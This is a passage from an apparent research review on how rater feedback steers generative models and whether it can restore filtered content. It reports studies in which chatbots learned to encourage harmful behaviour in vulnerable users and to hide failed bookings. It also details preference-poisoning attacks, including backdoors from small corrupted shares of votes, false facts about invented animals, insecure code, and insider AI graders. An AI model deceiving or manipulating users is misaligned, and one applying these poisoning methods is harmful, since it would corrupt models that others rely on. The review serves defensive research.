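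With 1,000 personalities, an agent seldom found its own favorites among the 100 published images shown at the start of a session, so it probably had to start from an image that suited a different taste. The researchers suggest that this may have produced the extra variety, but they have not tested it. If they are right, Stanley arrived at his car through the same mechanism.

The higher coverage comes partly from busy patterns that nobody could interpret, which can count as variety. They made up between 10% and 20% of the images in the collections with many personalities. Random choice scored almost as well as the default model for a similar reason. The personalities widened the range of images but made hardly any difference to how close a collection came to depicting 1,824 common objects, as shown in the last column of the table.

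Memory could make the agents' images less varied. When each agent could see its previous ten steps, visual coverage fell to 0.512, and several runs filled up with almost photographic images of soda-can lids. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, shows one such run of 3,123 images, where every image on the top-rated list is a soda-can lid with a perfect score of 5. The same model chose and rated the images, so no rater with different preferences could lower the lids' scores.

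The soda cans are also an example of content absent from training data. The small networks that drew them were untrained, but Gemini had learned from photographs, and its choices shaped the networks until they drew something it recognized. An AI rater's choices reflect its own training data, so if a developer filters a generator's data but uses an unfiltered model to judge the outputs, the filtered content may reappear.

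The human and AI collections both contain a car, but the two cars have different ancestries. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The AI line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. The researchers see larger leaps in the human line, although one pair of cars can't establish a general difference.

### The missing experiment

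None of these studies had hostile raters steer a generator after a category had been removed and its absence verified. Picbreeder had no training data to filter. The trained generators kept all their categories, and their raters were volunteers and hobbyists who meant no harm.

A direct test would need two image generators, one trained on a full collection and the other on the same collection with, for example, the giraffes removed. Researchers would check the filtered collection for any giraffes they had missed. They would also use a target-matching method, like the one Abdal and colleagues applied to StyleGAN, to test whether the second generator could produce a giraffe. Then one group of raters would breed pictures from both generators to try to get a giraffe, while a control group chose at random. If the first group failed only with the filtered generator, the target-matching result would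 help show whether that generator couldn't produce a giraffe or the raters couldn't find it.

| Study | Source of the pictures | Choosers | Main finding | Sense of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretan and colleagues | Small untrained networks | Over 500 registered users, plus anonymous visitors | Recognizable faces, animals and landscapes | Whole categories, with no training data at all |
| Woolley and Stanley | The same kind of networks | A program comparing images with a target | No success on three of six targets | Exact pictures, with no training data at all |
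| Bontrager and colleagues | GANs trained on shoes and faces | 16 volunteers, each working alone | Self-rated match of 3.8 out of 5 for shoes, 2.2 for faces | Exact items in well-covered categories |
| Gosselin and Schyns | Random pixels | Observers who believed they saw an S or a smile | The combined choices revealed the remembered image | Information, supplied by the observers |
| Hall and Yaman | GAN trained on 81,444 artworks | Five raters, scores averaged | Strangers preferred the results 60% of the time | Exact items at most; nobody checked against the training data |
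| Youngblood and colleagues | Diffusion models, with users' images and prompts | Participants in 368 events | Slightly more novelty in larger groups | Not measured; novelty is relative to other Artbreeder images |
| *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* | Small untrained networks | Gemini, with up to 1,000 personalities | More variety with many personalities, some of it noise | Whole categories, though the rater had training data |

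## Honest raters who do not represent the users

Picbreeder's users could each follow their own preferences, but a company that trains a chatbot on ratings usually produces one model for everyone. Honest ratings can steer that model toward outputs its users would not have chosen, either because the raters differ from the users or because of how training combines the ratings.

### Who ends up in the pool

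Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that the raters whom companies hire tend to be young and to live in the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Quality checks narrow the pool further. When Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from such countries for an experiment, they excluded 187, mostly for missing instructions hidden in the text.

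Companies don't have to pay users to rate their own conversations, which *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives as one reason for developers' growing interest in such ratings. But the ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Participation can be just as uneven among volunteers, as it was on Picbreeder.

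AI raters bring preferences from their own training data, as Gemini did when it replaced Picbreeder's users, and they don't always agree. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's rankings of chatbot answers with Gemini 3 Pro's. The agreement score was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so the two models put roughly three quarters of the pairs of answers in the same order.

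### How many preferences become one score

A reward model normally receives the prompt and the answers but no information about who voted. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need the money.

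Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answers without the grant, and leaving it out is worth 1 point to each of them. The other 40% need the grant, and mentioning it is worth 10 points to each. Averaged over all raters, mentioning the grant is worth 4 points and leaving it out is worth 0.6. But each rater casts one vote per comparison, so leaving it out wins with 60% of the votes.

The reward model turns that result into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot originally wrote both kinds of answer equally often, the RLHF formula multiplies the ratio between them by 1.5^(1/β). With β at 1, the chatbot leaves out the grant 60% of the time, matching the vote. With β at 0.1, it leaves it out 98% of the time, and the kind of answer the minority preferred nearly disappears.

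The example assumes that people with mild preferences always vote for their favorite. If they follow the rule used in reward modeling, people with a 1-point preference pick their favorite only 73% of the time, while people with a 10-point preference pick theirs nearly every time. Leaving out the grant then gets 44% of the votes and loses. Strong feelings can therefore count for more, but only by making votes more consistent, so they add no weight once a rater votes the same way every time.

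With more than two possible answers, the majority's favorite doesn't always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose the chatbot can also write several pages about grants:

| Answer | Ranking by the 60% | Ranking by the 40% | Average share of votes against the other two |
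|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of grants | 1st | 3rd | (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60% |
| One paragraph on grants | 2nd | 1st | (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70% |
| Several pages on grants | 3rd | 2nd | (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20% |

The single paragraph now wins, although 60% of raters would prefer no mention. It would lose if the several-page answer, which nobody ranks first, were not an option. The set of answers that the model happens to write can therefore change which group's preference wins.

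The theorem assumes unlimited votes, with raters comparing every pair of answers equally often, so it describes real training only roughly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help, because the votes don't record how much each person cares.

In this example, the raters lead the model to mention the grant rarely, even though it was in the training data. The model may still be able to describe the grant when someone asks about it directly.

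### A slight taste for certain words

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more than people do. To see whether preference training is responsible, Juzek and Ward took 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and cut each in half. Two versions of a small Llama model, one from before preference training and one from after, continued the first halves. The earlier version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, or about once in its whole output. The later version used it 51.4 times per million. The rate for the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million.

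The later version had also learned to follow instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of votes. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer these words. They had the later model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, removed versions with notorious words such as "realm", and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of the tested words. Participants from Africa and Southeast Asia preferred that version in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

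A preference this slight can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak, though no single rater would notice their influence. A 52.4% vote corresponds to a score gap of about 0.096. With β at 0.1, the RLHF formula multiplies the ratio of the preferred version to the other by 2.6. With β at 0.03, it multiplies the ratio by about 25.

The result for "nuanced" doesn't fit this explanation. Raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", although that word had increased more than any other. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out too much. The experiment makes it plausible that votes contribute to word overuse, but it doesn't show how much.

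The study also can't show that the raters' backgrounds mattered, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. The critics of words like "delve" are mostly in richer countries, so their tastes may differ from the raters'. Or anyone who skims an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. In either case, the words were rare rather than absent, since the model already used them before preference training.

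### When the raters are the users

Some of the raters for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT more flattering, were the users themselves. OpenAI believes that their ratings, combined with other changes in the update, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery, and the company went ahead. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage until it could withdraw the update.

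Recruiting raters who better matched the users would probably not have prevented this, because users had supplied the clicks and had also liked the model in testing. A click records how someone feels about an answer at that moment, and a person who enjoys being agreed with may later regret the decision that the agreement encouraged. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

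It is unclear how much the votes contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI reports no separate measurement for any of these changes. Flattery was already present, since the company had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and the votes probably helped make it more common.

Weak evidence suggests that votes increased sexual content in Replika, a companion chatbot with more than 10 million registered users. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 reviews of the app and selected 35,105 negative ones. A language model searched these for complaints of sexual harassment and people checked the matches, leaving 800 reviews. About 22% of the 800 described advances that continued after the user objected, and 13% described unwanted requests for photos or unwanted images.

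Replika confirms that it trains its model on users' upvotes and downvotes, and acknowledges that upvotes can teach the model to agree with people too much. These statements do not show that votes made the chatbot more sexual. Replika sold romantic features to paying subscribers, and its former head of AI told a reporter that sexual role-play was part of the business model, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had never promised adult content.

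The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that, according to Kuyda, the company had considered limiting romantic conversation but kept it because users said it eased loneliness. Managers made that decision, and it required no training on votes. The original model had also learned from conversations on the open web, which very likely included sexual ones, so votes would at most have made existing content more common.

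### A minority that the model can recognize

In the college example, the reward model had no information about which raters needed the grant. If students mention their income in their prompts, the generative model can learn to discuss the grant only with those who need it, so helping one group need not make answers worse for the other. Tailoring answers to users in this way can also do harm when a few users reward bad advice.

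Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. They used other language models to simulate the users. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in. The team trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, the method that needs only a yes or no for each answer, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

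When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of users reward it, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues reported that the effect did not depend on describing the vulnerable users as gullible.

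The other 98% of users voted on different prompts, so their votes couldn't cancel out the harmful ones. For the same reason, adding more ordinary users to the pool would not have protected the minority. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find about two with vulnerable users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either, since the model scored the same as before the training.

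Two countermeasures had mixed results. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. However, when this filter was applied to a booking assistant that had learned to hide failed bookings, the assistant stopped claiming that the bookings had gone through and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

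Paid raters make this kind of targeting harder because the model usually has no information about them. It can learn only what works on the average rater, unless the raters also write the prompts.

Real users might not have rewarded the chatbot in the same way, and the experiment doesn't estimate how many would. It is better evidence of how training uses a small group's votes than of how common such groups are. The harmful advice was rare but present at first, because KTO can only reinforce answers the model has already written. Slightly more permissive answers must have appeared among its samples, and later rounds built on them. The rule of giving such advice only to certain users may have been a new combination, though nobody checked whether Llama's original training data contained anything like it.

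### When the better answer carries a bias

Raters can also reward something they don't want because it comes with something they do. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering when the model being trained creates the link between the two. If its better-written answers also tend to promote a particular brand, raters will choose them for the writing, and their votes will reward the promotion as well. This can happen even if the model doesn't detect that it is in training.

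To test this, they used the word "AI" as a harmless substitute for a bias. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with good answers that used the word and poor answers that didn't, in about equal numbers. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team trained the model on these rankings.

The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% with both RLHF and DPO. Although the original link applied only to prompts with "can you", the word spread to answers of every kind. Choosing the best of 16 answers, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, raised the share from 20% to 60%.

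The rater, GPT-4.1, did not favor the word "AI" itself. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. In a survey, people made the same choices as GPT-4.1. In 36% of their pairs, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. A more representative pool of raters would not have helped, because the raters were right that the answers they preferred were better.

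The effect depended on the link between quality and bias. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word "AI" equally good, the word did not become more common. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 still raised their share from 11% to 33%. Best-of-16 selection also amplified nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a tendency toward self-preservation.

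Training on these votes could also introduce the bias into models that had no such link. It raised the share of answers with the word from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. In a separate test, amplification appeared once these votes made up 5% of a dataset that otherwise contained ordinary votes.

Collecting fresh votes after each round of training made the word spread much more slowly by the fifth round, because both answers in most of the newer pairs contained it and the votes no longer favored it. But the answers also improved more slowly. Three reward models designed to ignore misleading features either failed to stop the spread or lost much of the gain in quality.

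The researchers had put the bias into the first model themselves, and even the other two models used the word in at least one answer in ten, so the content was present in all three. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link arises in ordinary training. Weaker links are probably common, since the features of good writing rarely occur alone.

### What a broader pool changes

People from different backgrounds also disagree about what is harmful. In *Whose view of safety?* (2025), people chosen to cover many combinations of demographic traits rated AI-generated images for 1,000 prompts. The paper reports that groups differed significantly in what they saw as harmful, and that these differences depended on the context. A pool of raters drawn from one group would therefore miss some of the harm that others see.

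Developers who record the disagreement still have to decide how the model should handle it. In the two-answer college example, a chatbot trained on a rater pool that exactly matches the users will still leave out the grant if 60% of users prefer the answer without it. Broadening the pool changes which answer the chatbot favors only if it changes which answer most raters prefer. If 60% of the hired raters were high-income but only 45% of the users were, a matching pool would give the grant 55% of the votes. With β at 0.1, the chatbot would then mention the grant in 88% of its answers, and high-income users would usually get the answer they like less.

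Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when raters disagree. A developer can then reward answers by the low end of the range, so an answer that some raters love and others find dangerous scores poorly. This protects people who see a harm, but it gives a small group more power to block an answer that most people want.

Even a representative pool can reward harmful content. In the booking experiment, no user could see that a booking had failed, so any sample of users would have rewarded the lie. The instructions raters receive can matter as much as who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained a separate reward model on each part and tested both on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot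 into giving a harmful answer.

The reward model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The one trained on harmlessness did so for only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary questions. A model trained on both preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts. Using the low end of a range of scores cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

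In that test, the reward models compared harmful answers that already existed. Honest raters who value helpfulness might also favor biology that was filtered out of a model's training data if the model wrote some of it in reply to a student's question, though most couldn't tell correct details from wrong ones.

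## Malicious raters

Raters can have a reason to lie even when they mean no harm. In the college example with three possible answers, the single paragraph on grants won with an average of 70% of the votes, against 60% for no mention. The high-income raters preferred no mention and liked the paragraph second best. If they pretend to like the paragraph least, its average falls to 40% and no mention wins with 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how a developer combines votes can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, so the developer has to plan for dishonest voting.

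Unlike raters who only want a chatbot that suits them better, malicious raters want the model to fail other people, or to repeat something false or dangerous. How much they can achieve depends on how many of them there are, whether they can add their own text, and what the honest raters want.

### When malicious votes outweigh honest ones

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's service. The rival retrains its model on users' choices, so the model drifts away from what real customers like.

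Let φ be the malicious share of the pool. Let u be *e* raised to the power of an ordinary user's rating of an output, and let m be the same for a malicious user. If users choose among very many samples at a time, Wei and Zhang's update rule implies that one round changes the average of u by

change = (1 − φ) × Var(u) / avg(u) + φ × Cov(u, m) / avg(m)

Var(u) is the variance of ordinary users' ratings across outputs. Cov(u, m) is the covariance between their ratings and those of malicious raters. It is positive if the two groups tend to like the same outputs and negative if one tends to like what the other dislikes.

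The first term is never negative. If the covariance is positive, the second term also helps, and the model keeps improving for ordinary users despite the malicious ones. If it is negative, the second term counteracts the first, and the model is not guaranteed to improve.

Suppose half of a model's pictures show airplanes and half show horses. Ordinary users favor airplanes by 3 to 1, and malicious users favor horses by 99 to 1. If 20% of users are malicious, the first round still shifts toward airplanes, by 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. But the share of airplanes levels off at about 71%, whereas ordinary users alone would have pushed it toward 100%. Because ordinary users' preference is much weaker, malicious users need only exceed about 34% of the pool for airplanes to lose ground from the first round.

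Mixing in real data doesn't restore the guarantee. Wei and Zhang derive a minimum for ordinary users' average when every round includes real data, but if the covariance is negative, that minimum is below the average for the real data. If the share of real data is high enough, though, the ceiling on how common any output can become also limits malicious choosers, because they can't pick a picture that hasn't appeared.

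Wei and Zhang tested their analysis on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes, with airplanes first. When an attacker reversed a carefully chosen 20% of the comparisons, the model produced mostly the three least popular classes. Reversing a random 20% did much less harm, though the results varied from run to run. Adding real data brought the class mix closer to the original but not to what users wanted. The images looked about as good as before, so a developer who checked only image quality would not have noticed the attack. As in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, all ten classes were already in the training data.

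### How many votes it takes

Most measurements of preference poisoning in language models concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a secret signal. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated malicious raters by corrupting part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. The simulated raters planted a signal that would make a chatbot comply with harmful requests.

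Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212 in all, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the signal was present. The team then trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF. The language model became reliably harmful only when the corrupted share reached about 5%, though 3% was enough if the team trained it for twice as long or aimed at a single harmful topic. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable.

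DPO appears much easier to corrupt than PPO. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a similar backdoor, while PPO required at least 4%.

The 0.5% figure is hard to compare with Rando and Tramèr's PPO results because it applies only to comparisons that the attacker selected using a model trained on the clean data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues picked comparisons at random, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model scored 3.42 with 0.5% selected corruption and 3.43 with 4% random corruption. Those scores came after five passes through the data, while Rando and Tramèr's main PPO experiments used one. After two passes, the 0.5% attack had scored only 2.09.

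Carefully selecting which comparisons to corrupt seems to help more with DPO, where it made a large difference, than in RLHF with PPO, where Rando and Tramèr gained little from choosing the most harmful examples. One likely reason is that DPO adjusts the language model directly on each comparison, so an attacker can look for the comparisons that will change it most. With PPO, a corrupted comparison first has to change the reward model. The language model then has to write harmful answers during training for the reward model to score highly, and the attacker can't write those answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that these two stages make PPO harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF also tolerates some bad votes because honest raters disagree so often. Neither team tested its explanation directly.

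An outside rater would struggle to choose which comparisons to corrupt, because the most useful ones differed between models. Llama's had almost no overlap with those of two other models. Without a secret signal, an attacker had to corrupt about 25% of the data, even when selecting the comparisons carefully. Poisoning was more effective with a weaker KL penalty, as the reweighting formula would suggest.

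Some attacks may need smaller percentages than these. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate bounds on how many votes an attacker must reverse to produce a given reward model. They find that existing attacks often reverse more votes than necessary, especially when the dataset is large and the reward model uses few features to score answers. However, they assume the attacker can see the whole dataset, which an ordinary user can't. An attacker who can only add new comparisons may need a large number of them, according to a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

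Backdoor experiments provide little evidence about absent content, because the harmful answers were already in the dataset as the ones honest raters had rejected, and the attack only changed which answers were labeled as preferred. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao et al., 2024) added 1% to 5% of the data as comparisons containing new answers that praised or criticized a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola. The reward models then scored such answers above the original favorites 80% to 95% of the time, and one round of further training usually doubled how often the language model wrote them. But the attackers supplied those answers rather than only rating existing ones, and the model had already learned about Coca-Cola.

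### Teaching a model about an invented animal

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing absent content. They made up animals, including a "wag" that supposedly lives in the African jungle, and tried to get a language model to describe them as real. Nobody could have inferred the attacker's description of a wag from the model's earlier training data, so the information was absent in the strongest of the four senses.

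One experiment used KTO to train Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples of feedback, 90% ordinary and 10% poisoned. In one version, the attacker could write the training examples directly. In the other, the attacker could only send prompts and vote on the answers, as any user of a chat product can.

In the main test, the model chose between two statements, one describing the animal as real and one denying that it exists. In a second test, it answered an open question about what the animal was. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment with false financial news and with insecure computer code.

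| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's access | False or insecure option chosen from two | Open-ended answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Writes training data | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animals | Prompts and votes | 51% to 65% | Little effect at first; 16% with 5,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 81% | Little effect except at high volumes |
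| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, trained with DPO | Prompts and votes | 11% | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time, according to the latest version of the paper. The paper has also given this baseline as 0.05%. The increase to 51% is large from either baseline, but a model that guessed would choose the false statement half the time, so this result could mean only that the model had stopped favoring the true one. The 65% result, from a second variant of the attack, is better evidence that the model had come to favor the false one.

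The two-option test also supplies the false statement, so the model only has to choose it, not produce it. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead, the model mostly went back to its earlier answers after training on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the model's answers described the invented animal as real or showed similar influence. The researchers expect more poisoned feedback to raise this figure, but they haven't shown this.

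The model was much easier to steer toward insecure code. With only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of its open-ended solutions contained the security flaw, a common programming shortcut that the model very likely knew already. Consistent with the reweighting argument, Hillel and colleagues conclude that making a model favor something it has already learned is easier than teaching it a new concept that conflicts with what it knows.

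The false claim about wags came from the attacker's own prompts. In separate checks, three models repeated such claims in 43% to 68% of attempts, which gave the attacker answers to vote for. The votes then made the model keep repeating the claim when prompts no longer contained it. A malicious rater who could only vote on answers to other people's prompts would almost certainly never have seen the attacker's description of a wag.

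The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary user can add a little new information to a model, at least a small one. It doesn't show that votes can create information that neither the model nor the attacker had. It also used simulated conversation records, not a live product, and companies may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

The number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share. For false financial news, 100 poisoned examples were enough to have a measurable effect. Even with 100 ordinary examples for each poisoned one, the model chose the false news 73% of the time in the two-option test, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all favor the same result, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion, because raising the poisoned share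 strengthened their backdoors more than training the model for longer on the same data. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter.

The DPO results were also far weaker than those with KTO, although the paper calls them comparable. A developer can't assume from this that DPO is safer, because models trained with it learned backdoors well from carefully selected data.

### Limiting each person's influence

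A company can cap how many votes from one account enter a training run. If 100 poisoned examples are enough to have an effect and the cap is five, an attacker needs 20 accounts; 5,000 examples would take 1,000 accounts. A cap makes an attack harder, but someone who can easily open many accounts can still get around it. None of the experiments above tested caps directly.

Another approach limits how much any small set of ratings can affect the model, whoever submitted them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes dividing a preference dataset into 20 parts and training a separate copy of the model on each. The copies vote on every token of an answer. Each poisoned comparison is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one copy.

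This makes it possible to prove that a given number of poisoned comparisons can't change the result. The basic version of the method could guarantee the first token in about 95% of cases with one poisoned comparison, and in about 46% with nine. If a company put all of a user's votes in the same part, the guarantee would cover nine malicious users instead of nine votes. That is still very few for a service with millions of users, and the company would have to run 20 models to write one answer.

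*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to limit the effect of votes without identifying which are malicious. In a simplified version of DPO, reversing a vote changes training by an amount that depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one won. The developer can therefore calculate each comparison's potential effect in advance, then remove the comparisons with the largest effects or give them less weight.

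Yang and colleagues prove that after the developer removes votes on the most different pairs of answers, there is a limit on how far any attacker with a fixed number of reversed votes can move training. On three preference datasets, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact comparisons. Removal also discards honest votes on the most different pairs, which shifts the model even when nobody has attacked it. The proof doesn't cover full-size language models, and the team's experiments beyond the simplified setting used only small networks.

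### Filtering out suspicious votes

Looking for unusual votes has worked poorly as a defense so far. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several detection methods from research on image classifiers. When they removed the 10% of comparisons that the model fitted worst, they missed most of the corrupted ones. Removing those it fitted best caught about 60% of one kind of corruption but did badly on two others. Baumgärtner and colleagues also found detection ineffective, because their poisoned answers closely resembled the ordinary ones.

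Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, in *Insider Training*, tested attacks and defenses against each other under more realistic constraints. Their attacker was an insider or a misaligned AI system inside the company, not an outside rater. In one attack, an AI grader that was supposed to reward short answers also secretly rewarded praise of a target, either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The attack worked when a quarter of the 500 training prompts encouraged the model to mention the target.

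Three filters caught between 2% and 68% of the poisoned samples, depending on the attack. The best result came from using a filter that looked for clusters of similar prompts against the turkey attack. Against one of the United Kingdom attacks, the filters caught 6% to 11%, while deleting samples at random caught 7%. The attacks also lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by 10 to 15 percentage points, which might have alerted a real developer.

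False alarms are a serious problem when malicious votes are rare. Suppose one vote in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 68% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest votes. Out of a million votes, the filter would remove 680 malicious ones and nearly 10,000 honest ones. Draganov and colleagues found that false alarms can be far more common on unfamiliar data. They set one filter to flag 10% of clean samples, but it flagged 78% of a harmless dataset that developers use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

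The honest votes a filter removes may also come disproportionately from a minority. Wei and Zhang warn that removing unusual preferences can bias a model against smaller groups of users. They also designed their attack to keep its votes close to normal ones. A strict filter could therefore make the honest pool less representative and still miss the attacker.

### Keeping users' text out of training

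The results for the invented animal suggest a more specific defense. If new information enters through prompts, a company can train only on votes for answers to prompts it wrote itself, or discard answers that repeat a factual claim from the user's message. This looks promising, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test it.

For paid raters, Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. In the dataset they used, the same person did both, which let their simulated attacker plant the secret signal and then reward the harmful response. With the jobs separated, an attacker would have to cooperate with the other person or happen to receive the right prompt.

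Developers can also use separate data for each stage of training. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attack weakened when the reward model and the language model learned from different data. Rando and Tramèr likewise assumed in their attack that the same prompts would appear in both stages.

All of these measures have drawbacks. A company that discards users' own prompts learns less about what its customers ask and what problems they have. The measures also leave ordinary voting in place, so malicious raters can still amplify content that the model already produces by itself.

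### Testing every update

A company can compare each new version of a model with the previous one before releasing it, and go back if anything is worse. General tests are unlikely to be enough to detect an attack. Zephyr scored 63.2% on a short test of general knowledge before the attacker's data went in and 62.9% afterward, although the model now described invented animals as real. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, corrupting even 10% of the reward model's training data did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

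Targeted tests can work well if the developer knows what to look for. If a model describes a wag as a real animal in 16% of its answers, asking it about wags 20 times gives a 97% chance of seeing this at least once. To find topics to test, the developer can search recent votes for claims that suddenly became popular, then ask both the old and new models about them. Such tests are less useful against a backdoor, because only the attacker knows the secret signal that triggers it.

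## What this means for filtering training data

A developer who filters dangerous biology out of a model's training data is relying on an argument like this:

1. The filter removes the biology from the training data.
2. A model that has never seen the biology can't produce it.
3. Later training, including training on votes, doesn't add it.
4. The model will therefore stay unable to produce it.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but each is only partly true. A filter misses some text, a model can build some content from what remains, and later training can add text that the filter never checked. Filtering should work much better for technical details that few raters know than for content that anyone can recognize or that the model can assemble from permitted parts.

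### How much a filter removes

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents to see what a filter missed, so researchers usually judge a filter by testing the trained model on the filtered subject, and their results vary widely.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents with the highest scores and trained a new model from scratch. The new model answered 30.8% of multiple-choice questions about such weapons correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would get 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, which limits what the test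 could show.

The researchers also compared several ways of spotting harmful documents. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate on test documents written by a language model. Yet when they combined it with the small model, the resulting filter slightly raised accuracy on the harmful questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. A filter's score on labeled examples is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing it.

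O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much, and their filter had a larger effect. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that measured how much probability they gave each possible answer without seeing the others, and they showed no loss of general abilities. Ordinary multiple-choice scores are harder to trust, because a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% on the original version of the biology test.

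A filter can also work on single tokens. If a harmless article about farming contains one sentence about a disease, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead replaced only the unwanted tokens with a placeholder. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

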